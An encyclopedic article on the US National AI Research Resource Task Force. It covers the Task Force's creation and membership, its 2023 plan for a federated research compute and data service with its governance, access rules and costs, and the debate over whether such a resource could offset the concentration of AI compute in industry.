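# The NAIRR Task Force and its plan for a US national AI research resource

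## How the Task Force was created and how it worked, 2020 to January 2023

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force was a committee of 12 experts that advised the US government between June 2021 and early 2023. Congress had asked it whether and how the country should build a shared service to give researchers and students the computing power, data, software and training they need to work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, ran the committee jointly with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), set out a plan for a service costing about $2.6 billion over six years.

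The Task Force was legally a federal advisory committee. Congress, presidents and agencies create such committees, under many names, to get advice from people outside the government (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). The Task Force could recommend a NAIRR but had no power to build or run one.

### Compute, data and where academics got them

Most modern AI systems learn from examples. In training, a program processes a large collection of text, images or measurements and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. The processing power for this work is called "compute" and is usually measured in hours on GPUs, chips that do many small calculations at once. Researchers need good data to train on, and with little compute they can train only small models and run few experiments.

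The data also has to be stored near the machines. The NAIRR Task Force's *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022) estimates that a terabyte, roughly the size of a large public collection of speech recordings, takes several hours to transfer over a fast regional network, one to ten minutes within a computer center, and only a few seconds from the storage of the cluster that does the training. Many training sets are several terabytes in size.

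Before the NAIRR, American academics had three main ways to get computing time beyond what their campus owned. NSF paid for supercomputers at university centers, such as those in San Diego and Austin, and researchers applied for time on them through an NSF program called XSEDE. The Department of Energy's national laboratories ran some of the largest machines in the country, including those at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and took applications from outside scientists. Researchers could also rent computing time from a commercial cloud company, using grant money or credits from the company. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), for example, had $2 million in Amazon cloud credits to hand out in 2020, according to its *HAI 2020 Annual Report* (2021).

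The NAIRR Task Force found in 2022 that many existing research computers were oversubscribed or close to capacity. AI researchers shared them with every other science that needs large computations. Costs at the frontier of AI were also rising. In slides arguing for a national solution, Stanford HAI put the cost of training Google's next chatbot at $1.5 million.

### The call for a national research cloud

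The best-known proposal also came from HAI. In late 2019 its co-directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, called on the government to create a National Research Cloud, according to Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*. They wanted government, universities and industry to offer academics affordable computing and secure access to large government datasets. HAI's leaders wrote in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* that this could be among the most strategic research investments the federal government had ever made.

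HAI then organized a joint letter to the President and Congress from the presidents and provosts of 22 universities. The letter's immediate request was only for a task force to work out how to set up the cloud, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*. The signatories wanted OSTP to convene it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Stanford University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud*. All 22 universities were among the top 30 in computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource*, but the argument was mostly about other institutions. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy said that at a college in a state like Kansas, "there's no way for you to ..."

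The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress on keeping the country's lead in the technology, backed the research cloud more out of concern about rivalry with other countries than about fairness between universities. It had been urging closer cooperation between universities, industry and government, as VentureBeat reported in *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). The Commission held that "the consolidation of the AI industry threatens U.S. technological competitiveness," a line Stanford RegLab later quoted. By early July 2020 Google, IBM and Microsoft were also backing the research cloud, The Washington Times (2020) reported, and Amazon's cloud division supported the bill in Congress. All four companies sell cloud computing, so each could hope to become a supplier.

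In HAI's own account, its request in early 2020 led directly to the task force act that Congress passed that December. That probably oversimplifies events, since many others were pushing for the same thing. But the universities did get what their letter had asked for at that stage, a task force rather than the cloud itself.

### What Congress asked for

The provision became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a division of the annual defense authorization act. Parker and Gianchandani noted this in *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2021), a set of slides from their time as the first co-chairs. The law used the term "resource" in place of the earlier "cloud". The U.S. Code defines the resource as a system that gives researchers and students in all fields access to compute, "co-located" with public datasets ready for use in AI, along with educational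 tools and user support. The definition does not require a commercial cloud or a single machine in one place.

Congress told the Task Force to study whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and then to draw up a roadmap for establishing and sustaining one. The first task was less open than it sounds, because the next subsection of the U.S. Code requires the Task Force to write an implementation plan, without making the plan conditional on the study's findings.

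The plan had to contain nine elements:

- **Purpose:** goals for the NAIRR, and metrics for success.
- **Control and money:** an agency or organization to take responsibility for it, a model for governing it and allocating its resources, a way to sustain it with federal funds and private partners, and a list of agency roles and milestones.
- **Contents:** the capabilities that a shared computing infrastructure needs, and ways around the barriers that keep researchers from using government data.
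- **Protection:** an assessment of security needs and access controls, and another of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

In this part of the law, Congress defined "ownership" as responsibility and accountability for building and developing the NAIRR, so the Task Force was free to propose a service whose machines belonged to many organizations.

The Task Force had to consult many parties, including the Director of National Intelligence and civil and disability rights organizations. Members from outside the government received travel expenses but no pay. The Task Force had to submit an interim report within 12 months of the last member's appointment and a final report six months after that.

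### The members

Congress split the 12 seats equally among government, universities and private organizations. It required the appointments to be made within 120 days, by the start of May 2021. OSTP and NSF announced the members on June 10, nearly six weeks late. The affiliations below come from the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021).

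| Government | Universities | Private organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Lynne Parker, OSTP (co-chair) | Julia Lane, New York University | Daniela Braga, DefinedCrowd |
| Erwin Gianchandani, NSF (co-chair) | Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | Mark Dean, retired, formerly of IBM and the University of Tennessee |
| Frederick Streitz, Department of Energy | Michael Norman, University of California, San Diego | Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI |
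| Elham Tabassi, National Institute of Standards and Technology | Dan Stanzione, University of Texas at Austin | Andrew Moore, Google |

Both co-chairs changed before the Task Force finished its work. In October 2021 Manish Parashar replaced Gianchandani as the NSF co-chair. Parashar headed the NSF office responsible for research computing and had briefed the Task Force that August, as an outside speaker, on ways to own and govern a national AI research resource. Parker, the OSTP co-chair, left in August 2022, and Tess DeBlanc-Knowles, a policy adviser in the same White House office, took over. The other ten members stayed to the end.

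Several members came from organizations that could become providers to a NAIRR. Moore ran Google Cloud's AI business. Stanzione directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Norman directed the San Diego Supercomputer Center when he was appointed, according to the center's *SDSC Director Michael Norman Named to Federal Task Force* (2021). In August, however, an interim director, Frank Würthwein, represented the center at a Task Force meeting. Streitz worked at Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory.

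The section of the U.S. Code that created the Task Force has no clause on conflicts of interest. It describes the members as "representatives" of their sectors, which suggests that Congress wanted those interests represented. Other committees had stricter rules. In June 2021, for example, NSF told its astronomy advisers to recuse themselves from any advice that would affect the institutions that employed them, according to NSF's *FACA & Conflicts of Interest* (2021). Such a strict rule would have been hard to apply to the Task Force, since a NAIRR would affect nearly every research university in the country.

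### Meetings and public comment

The Task Force held 11 public online meetings between July 28, 2021 and January 13, 2023. Between meetings, working groups each took up one subject, such as compute, data, security or governance, and members brought draft findings back to the full group. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, did much of the staff work. Ten of the 12 staff and contributors listed in the final report came from the institute.

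The first sessions covered existing programs and facilities. At the opening meeting, Gianchandani shared early lessons from federal trials that gave researchers access to commercial clouds, and officials from the National Institutes of Health described STRIDES, their own program for this, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). In August, the members heard from people who ran shared scientific computing at Oak Ridge, San Diego and the University of Illinois. They also heard from technology officers at Alabama A&M and Jackson State, historically Black universities of the kind a NAIRR was supposed to reach.

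Later meetings covered data and user support, and then privacy and civil rights, where the speakers included Deborah Raji of Mozilla and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. In February 2022 the Task Force heard from six prospective users, including researchers from Morehouse College, Florida A&M and a startup. In April it discussed how to review AI projects for ethical problems before giving them resources.

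The NAIRR Task Force said it engaged 65 experts. Its appendices list 49 speakers at the public meetings and 20 specialists whom members consulted separately, for a total of 68 people, since one person is on both lists.

The public could respond to two requests for comment. OSTP and NSF issued the first in July 2021 and extended the deadline by a month, to October 1. They asked which services to prioritize, what building blocks already existed, what role public-private partnerships should play, and where a NAIRR might fail to widen access. The request drew 84 responses, including those from Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, the American Civil Liberties Union, several national laboratories and the AI developer Anthropic.

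The members voted on their interim report on May 20, 2022, at a meeting with no other business, and submitted it on May 25, as MeriTalk reported. This was within the year that Congress had allowed. In the report, they gave a general vision of the NAIRR and preliminary recommendations, leaving the detailed roadmap for later.

The second request for comment, on those recommendations, opened the same day and closed on June 30. It drew far fewer responses than the first. The final report gives the number as 23 in one place and 24 in another; 24 is probably right, since the list of respondents has 24 names. Of the large cloud companies that responded to the first request, only IBM responded again. A public listening session on June 23 drew 48 people, of whom only eight spoke. It was scheduled for two hours but ended after about 55 minutes.

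### The final report and the vote

At the first of the four remaining meetings, in July 2022, officials from Canada, France, Japan, Britain, Brazil and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described what other governments were doing. In September, to make sure they agreed, the members went back over how the NAIRR would host data, who would govern it, and how much capacity it would offer on its first day, according to the White House's *Readout of the Ninth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022).

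At the October meeting, members discussed which federal agency should be the NAIRR's administrative home, meaning the agency that would fund and oversee the organization running it. They considered the qualities such an agency would need and how to keep the NAIRR a national service while one agency administered it. They also agreed on the merits of a pilot that could use existing machines to serve researchers while the full NAIRR was being built, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022).

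By law the final report was due in late November 2022. As of its October meeting, the Task Force planned to hold one more session on December 7 and submit the report that month. It held its last meeting on January 13, 2023, solely for the vote.

A "majority" of the Task Force approved the report, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President*. The article gives no vote count and names no one who voted against, so the word could reflect a split vote, a few absences or just loose wording. Members did disagree on at least one point, the choice of NSF as the administrative home, which the Task Force presented as a majority opinion. It did not describe the plan as a whole that way. DeBlanc-Knowles told the meeting that the members were confident in the plan as a framework, but acknowledged that there were "perhaps even some items that we missed."

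The White House published the report on January 24. Congress's first question was whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and the members found that it was both. Under the law, the Task Force was to end 90 days after submitting the report, in late April 2023, and its records were to go to the National Archives.

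## The January 2023 plan: organization, access, capacity and cost

The Task Force proposed a federated service, in which different organizations own and run the parts and users reach all of them through one portal under common rules. The government would pay for new computers and datasets, connect them to existing ones, and hire an outside organization to run the combined service.

The NAIRR Task Force set four goals: spur innovation, bring a more diverse group of people into AI research, increase the country's capacity for that research, and advance trustworthy AI. A member told reporters that it was unusual for innovation in a key technology to be "so exclusive to private companies," Federal News Network reported.

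Each goal came with suggested measures, such as the number of startups that users founded. Diversity in the US AI field was low to begin with. Black graduates earned about 2 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020 and Hispanic graduates about 7 percent, while Black and Hispanic people make up about 14 and 19 percent of the population. The task force wanted evaluators to estimate what would have happened without a NAIRR, for example by looking at a similar field without such a service. AI research was already growing quickly, so a simple count of new researchers would have overstated the NAIRR's effect.

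### Money and authority

The NAIRR Task Force decided against having one agency run everything, though that would have been the simplest arrangement, because it expected a single agency to narrow the NAIRR to its own mission and neglect researchers who depended on other agencies. It acknowledged that putting one agency in charge would make ownership and responsibility clear.

The plan follows the model of the large federal laboratories where scientists from many fields come to use X-ray beams, neutrons or strong magnets. In 1999, the National Research Council reviewed these laboratories and described a model it called cooperative stewardship, in which one agency, the steward, builds and runs the core of the facility. Other agencies, companies and institutions help pay for the experimental stations around it.

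In the NAIRR, the core would be the portal, user support and coordination, and the computers and datasets would correspond to the experimental stations. Congress would therefore fund the two parts separately. The administrative home would receive about $65 million a year for the core and its evaluation, and several agencies would share $375 million a year to pay the resource providers. As steward, the administrative home would control only about 15 percent of the budget.

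A Steering Committee of senior officials from agencies with a stake in AI research would set the strategy. The director of the National AI Initiative Office, part of OSTP, would chair it. The committee would approve the budget, choose the organization that would run the NAIRR, and decide which resources to include. Every three years the chair would review the membership, and agencies could join or leave. This arrangement would depend heavily on goodwill, because Congress would have to fund several agencies for one shared purpose, and any of them could later leave.

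Most task force members chose NSF as the administrative home. They cited its ties with researchers in computer science and every other field of science and engineering, its long experience of funding shared computing, and its work on training and widening access. They thought these strengths would let NSF set up the NAIRR quickly. The final report does not name the members who disagreed or the agency they preferred.

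NSF would set up a Program Management Office of eight to ten federal employees, some of them on loan from other agencies. This office would supervise the Operating Entity, a non-government organization that would run the NAIRR from day to day. The Operating Entity could be a new body or a consortium of universities, companies and laboratories. It would build the portal, write the rules, support users and monitor the providers, but it would not operate most of the computers. Its leaders could allocate 5 to 10 percent of the resources at their discretion, for emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

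In their interim report, the members had also wanted a board of directors. They dropped the idea because a board and a Steering Committee might give the Operating Entity conflicting orders.

Resource providers would supply nearly everything users came for. A university center could expand its supercomputer, a cloud company could sell computing time, and others could host datasets, training materials or testbeds, which are simulated or real environments for trying out AI systems. Agencies would choose providers in joint competitions every two years. A provider that kept performing badly would go on probation and then lose its place. The NAIRR Task Force wanted to keep many large datasets beside the machines that process them. It also proposed a "data commons" where researchers would share and document datasets, perhaps in return for preferential access to the NAIRR.

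A Science Advisory Board, a Technology Advisory Board, an Ethics Advisory Board and a User Committee would advise the Operating Entity. Each would have six to eight members and meet at least twice a year. The Task Force was inconsistent about who would appoint them. In the main text, the Operating Entity picks them after an open call. In the draft bill at the back, the head of the NSF office picks them from the Operating Entity's recommendations. The bill would also have exempted these bodies from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governed the Task Force itself, but it would have required the NSF office to publish their members, meeting dates and a summary of their advice every year.

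The NSF office would also hire an independent evaluator to report annually on the NAIRR and the Operating Entity. The evaluator would first assess how well the service was working, then add results for users in years four to six, and broader effects only in years seven to nine, after the six years the budget covered.

### How a user would get computing time

Eligible users had to be in the United States and belong to a university or college, a nonprofit, a government agency, a federally funded research center, or a small business with a federal research grant. The NAIRR Task Force counted state, local and tribal agencies as eligible, but its draft bill did not list them, so NSF and the White House would have had to add them later. Researchers at larger companies could have limited access for work in the public interest.

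In *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022), Stanford HAI asked for a narrower start, with a pilot that admitted only higher-education researchers for its first three years. After the final report came out, HAI's policy director, Russell Wald, was somewhat reassured by the "limited levels" of access for small businesses, as quoted in HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). Wald misread the plan, which applied that limit to other private-sector researchers and counted small businesses with federal research grants among the primary users.

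A professor at a small college who wanted computing time for a machine learning class would submit a startup request, a short form that describes the project and shows that the applicant is eligible. It could cover about $1,000 worth of computing and storage, which the Task Force considered enough for one class for one semester. Staff at the Operating Entity would answer within two weeks, and the allocation would typically last a year and be renewable.

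A professor with a large research project would have to write a proposal describing the work, its funding and the computing it needed. Panels of experts would review these requests every quarter. They could approve a request, reject it, reduce it, or send the applicant to a more suitable machine. The computing an AI project needs is hard to estimate in advance, so users could ask for more time later.

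These two kinds of request made up the peer-review track. In a separate agency track, each participating agency would receive a share of the NAIRR's credits and decide who got them. An agency could attach credits to a research grant, so that a scientist who won funding would not have to apply separately for computing resources. Each agency's share would depend on factors such as its support for AI research, the resources it contributed and the number of requests it received. According to the White House, the task force members had agreed in September 2022 that the system must serve researchers both with and without federal funding. The peer-review track gave those without it a way to apply.

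Users who needed more than their free allocation could pay for the rest, if there was capacity to spare. People who did not qualify for free access could also buy time. The income would help expand the NAIRR.

### Security and ethics rules

In October 2022, according to the White House, the task force members had weighed whether to handle sensitive data through several tiers of access or through a fully open service with a single secure layer. They settled on tiers, but proposed starting with just two zones. NAIRR-Open would have a single login and prioritize ease of use, which suits classrooms and public datasets. NAIRR-Secure would hold material such as medical records and confidential government data, and a specialized provider would run it. The members expected it to open later because of the legal work involved. Researchers who wanted restricted federal data would still need approval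 through the existing process.

For both zones, the NAIRR Task Force adopted the Five Safes, a common framework for protecting data:

- **Safe projects:** reviewers approve the research.
- **Safe people:** users sign security agreements and complete training.
- **Safe settings:** a central platform manages security.
- **Safe data:** providers guard against breaches and against anyone identifying the people in a dataset.
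- **Safe outputs:** staff check what leaves the system.

The Operating Entity and the Ethics Advisory Board would write criteria for judging projects and resources by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Staff would quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discriminatory problems. They would also keep an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study the biases in them. All users would have to complete annual training on rights and responsibilities. A public registry would list each project's team, data, questions and methods.

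Wald liked the Ethics Advisory Board best, because researchers who need computing time have a strong reason to accept conditions on its use. HAI had itself proposed such a board. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at HAI, wanted to know more about how the NAIRR would protect people whose records the government contributed, and who would check that the resulting models did not expose private information. The Task Force left such details to the Operating Entity, so applicants could not tell from the plan what kinds of projects would fail an ethics review.

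### How much computing

Task Force members distinguished between capacity (how many users a system can serve) and capability (how large a single job it can run), and wanted the budget to allow for both, according to the White House's *Readout of the Eighth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022).

For the start of operations, the NAIRR Task Force set a target of 48 to 60 million hours on nodes with four GPUs each. A node is one computer in a cluster. The target appears to be annual, and it would take roughly 5,500 to 6,800 nodes running day and night to meet it. The Task Force described two ways to divide the hours:

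- 50,000 researchers and students could have 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks of continuous use of one node.
- 25,000 people could have 1,000 hours each, and up to 40 teams a year could work on problems at the scale of GPT-3, the language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that OpenAI introduced in 2020.

In the second case, the 25,000 individual users would use 25 million node-hours. This would leave 23 to 35 million for the 40 teams, or 575,000 to 875,000 each. To use that much in a year, a team would need to run 66 to 100 nodes (260 to 400 GPUs in total) continuously.

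At full operation, the target was 140 to 180 million hours, three times as many. This would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each, or serve 75,000 people and up to 120 large teams. The added hours would go toward serving more people, since each user would still get 1,000 hours and each team's share would hardly change.

According to a count made for the Task Force, about 405,000 researchers at American institutions published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but fewer than 15,000 published five or more. The plan's target of 150,000 users was about ten times the size of this smaller group, though the target also included students.

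For capability, the Task Force wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, nearly six times as many as GPT-3. The agencies could use an existing machine or buy a new one. Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had each built models with more than 1.5 trillion parameters in 2021, although parameter count is only a rough guide to the computing a model needs. The draft bill required a "large-scale machine-learning supercomputer" but set no minimum size. There was soon disagreement over whether these targets were high enough for frontier research.

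### What it would cost

The six-year budget had three parts.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The NAIRR Task Force put the total cost at about $2.6 billion in 2022 dollars, without adjusting for inflation or falling GPU prices.

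To estimate what the providers would cost, the Task Force started with one unnamed agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. Researchers had requested more computing time than was available, so the Task Force adjusted the figure upward and concluded that meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion. The agency's user community had about 19,000 people, so this comes to about $53 million per 1,000 users over the six years, or nearly $9,000 per user per year. The Task Force then accounted for other needs, such as data and training, and for the rapid growth it expected in AI research.

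The Task Force based its estimate of future need on past academic use, assuming that the average NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical researcher on the existing machines. But those researchers had planned their work around the computing time they could hope to get. The adjustment for excess demand covers time that people requested and did not receive, but not projects that nobody proposed because they were plainly too big.

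The budget is also hard to match with the number of users. At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would pay for about 42,000 people for six years, far fewer than the 150,000 in the capacity target. Newer chips and many students with small needs might explain the difference, but the final report does not show the calculation. Wald said it was difficult to put a figure on such an investment without running scenarios for factors such as how many people would use the NAIRR.

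The agencies would fund providers in rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Each round would support at least six providers for up to six years, so after three rounds the NAIRR would have at least 18. From then on, about a third of the resources would come up for replacement every two years. This would keep the equipment fairly current without shutting everything down at once.

No single award could exceed $200 million, so a round with $750 million and at least six awards could include at most three of that size. About $90 million of a maximum award would buy hardware and $110 million would pay for staff, power and maintenance, in line with a rule of thumb that a year's operation costs up to 20 percent of the purchase price. Any new trillion-parameter machine funded by one award alone could therefore cost no more than about $90 million to buy.

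If each round paid for a third of the full capacity over six years, an hour on a four-GPU node would cost roughly $2.10 to $2.60, even if none of the money went to data or training. That is probably too low for a NAIRR that relied mainly on commercial clouds. Wald noted that HAI's research had found federal machines in continuous use to be seven times cheaper than subsidized cloud credits. He wanted the government to move toward its own machines over time and wished the Task Force had said more about the mix, which it had left to the funding competitions.

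### The timetable, the pilot option and the draft bill

The NAIRR Task Force divided the work into four phases. In the first, which would last a year, Congress would provide the money, the agencies would form the Steering Committee, and NSF would set up its office and choose the Operating Entity. In the second, the Operating Entity would hire staff, write its policies, build the portal and help organize the first competition for providers. The third phase would begin when the NAIRR opened to users, no later than nine months after the Operating Entity received its award and 21 months after the program began. In the fourth phase, the NAIRR would reach steady operation by the fourth year.

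The 21-month target was tight. The first competition for providers might open only 18 months in, so the NAIRR would have to start mostly with existing machines and commercial cloud contracts. The date for full capacity is less clear. The Task Force expected it near the end of "year 2," which seems to mean about 36 months in, since the first 12 months counted as year 0. But each round of funding would pay for only a third of that capacity, and the third round would come four years after the first. A more plausible estimate elsewhere in the plan allowed three years from the opening just to fund everything.

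Researchers would have had to wait nearly two years for any of this, so the plan included an optional pilot, which the members had discussed in October. NSF's new office would give existing computing centers and data services extra money to take on AI researchers, and would invite applications from across the field. The pilot could start within the first year and would wind down once the NAIRR was fully operational. The office would apply what it had learned from the pilot. The Task Force did not say how large the pilot should be or include a budget line for it.

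The NAIRR needed a law as well as money, and the Task Force drafted a bill, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Act. It would have given NSF's director 12 months to establish the NAIRR and required some free access for users. It would also have authorized $440 million a year for fiscal years 2023 to 2028, a total of $2.64 billion, without dividing the money among the agencies. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. Fiscal year 2023 had begun nearly four months before the White House published the plan in late January 2023.

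## The dispute over whether a shared resource can offset concentrated computing power

The NAIRR Task Force argued for public spending on the grounds that leading AI research needs a lot of compute and data, and that large companies, rich universities and national laboratories hold most of both. In its view, other researchers move to the companies or stay out of the field, so fewer kinds of people do AI research, and they work on fewer kinds of problems. If the government gave everyone access, it argued, the range of people and problems would widen.

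The Task Force also noted that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new AI companies fell. This is weak evidence about compute, since investors can favor a few large companies for many reasons. Critics disputed most of the other steps in the Task Force's argument. Some doubted that compute was what academics lacked, and others expected the public money to end up with the companies that already dominated the field.

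### Whether compute is what academics lack

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) counted 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won a well-known image recognition contest that year. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how much different groups of companies and universities would have published at AI conferences without that shock. Large technology companies published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

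Ahmed and Wahed provide good evidence that AI research became more concentrated after 2012, but it is less clear that compute was the reason. They inferred the role of compute partly from the wording of papers, which suggested that large companies were doing more deep learning, a GPU-intensive kind of AI, than universities were. The companies also had private datasets and were hiring professors away from universities, which could help explain the concentration.

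In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable AI models. Among the models that used the most compute for their time, the share from academic labs fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The largest academic-led self-supervised model, a type that includes language models, came from a team that used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it still used less than 1 percent of the compute of the largest company model.

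However, a 2022 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that US AI researchers rated talent as more important than compute. CSET published the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly from academics. Ninety percent rated talent or specialized knowledge as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours.

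The survey would have missed many of the researchers whom Ahmed and Wahed thought the field had crowded out, because Gelles and colleagues drew their list from people who had published in leading AI venues or already worked in AI jobs. Less than 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 people on the list responded. GPU-hours also don't account for differences between chips. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry-affiliated teams at a leading 2021 conference used hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

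Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent was deliberately choosing projects "where I'm not blocked by these things." Even so, 76 percent had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked compute, and the heaviest users worried most about future access. The survey probably shows that most researchers could find useful work within their limits, at least in 2022.

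Those limits were still tight two years later. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions around the world. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Meanwhile, industry's share of notable models kept growing. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that it was nearly 90 percent in 2024, when the research group Epoch AI identified no notable models from academia. The United Nations University reports that it passed 90 percent in 2025.

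Compute seems to matter less for research papers than for building notable models. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the top fifth by GPU power accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the total each year but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other factors, a tenfold increase in GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. These results are reassuring about the papers academics publish, but they don't cover projects that were never started.

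The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) thought the Task Force had the wrong priority. In a comment in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), it argued that underrepresented researchers needed computing power less than they needed real-world data, which companies and agencies guard closely. The CSET survey partly supports this, since researchers rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. But when Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 238 chose data. Grant money, which can buy either, was the most popular answer, with 325.

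CSET also worried that large-scale public compute might widen the gap because heavy users would claim it first. Usage of older national programs gives this concern some support. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users on national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The Task Force's short application for small projects was meant to help newcomers, but an easier form does not give a professor with a heavy teaching load the time or staff to use the machines.

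### Whether the money would strengthen the cloud companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the Task Force to recommend against a shared resource. They argued that for years only the large technology companies could supply enough compute and the software tools that researchers use on it. A program meant to counter those companies' power would therefore, they said, pay them to expand and make them harder to regulate. The institutes wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on AI's social effects, and ways for the public to influence how AI is used.

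They had some reason to expect a rented service. Etchemendy, who had helped start the campaign for a research cloud, had told *Science* that a government supercomputer center would be "obsolete within a few years." CSET's own comment to the Task Force, Cary's *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, favored access through CloudBank, an NSF program that connects researchers to commercial clouds.

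The Task Force's answer was to choose providers through competitions that both public computing centers and cloud companies could win. This undercuts the claim that a NAIRR had to run on the companies' infrastructure. But the Task Force set no target for the mix of public and commercial providers, so cloud companies could still have won a large part of the money.

Owning computers is usually cheaper than renting them if they stay busy. Stanford HAI's researchers had estimated a sevenfold saving, and Khandelwal and colleagues give a more modest example. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-center GPU, cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If the first figure excludes running costs, adding up to 20 percent of the purchase price a year, the Task Force's rule of thumb, would bring the five-year total to at most $400,000,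 still well below the rental price. Renting is better for short bursts of work or for a service that has to open quickly.

The cloud market is also less concentrated than the critics' language suggests. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, about the same as a market of seven equal-sized companies, according to the supply-chain analysis *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is below the 1,800 at which a market counts as highly concentrated, so a competition between providers could be genuine.

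Public ownership would not end the dependence on large companies, though. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses, and found that the ten most common types of GPU all came from Nvidia. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the 2021 response, was still skeptical in April 2024, after the pilot had begun (Marketplace, *Who benefits from a national AI program?*, 2024).

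### Whether the scale was enough

The Task Force used GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, as its yardstick for a large project, but this soon became outdated. According to Allen and Taufer, the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, or growing more than fivefold every year.

An A100 chip can do at most about 310 trillion operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 percent of that. On such chips, each of the plan's large teams would get 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a year, enough to train GPT-3 three to five times. If the computing used to train the leading models grew fivefold a year, it would have passed that level about a year after GPT-3. Newer chips would raise each team's total several times over, which might delay that point by another year. A team would still probably have been well behind the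 frontier before the NAIRR opened.

The plan's other target, a machine that could train a trillion-parameter model, is a poor guide to whether the resource could offset concentrated computing power. According to UNU, reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while outside estimates of training compute have kept rising.

Private investment in AI in 2021 alone was about 35 times the plan's six-year budget. Much of that investment presumably paid for things other than research computing, but no plausible increase in the NAIRR's budget would close the gap.

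Money might matter less if progress came mainly from ideas. In the CSET survey, 59 percent of researchers strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, but 40 percent expected it to do so over the next one. The share citing better algorithms rose from 31 percent for the past decade to 53 percent for the next. But testing a new algorithm often takes many experiments, so a lab with more compute than a university can test more ideas. Companies also keep many of their methods secret. UNU notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

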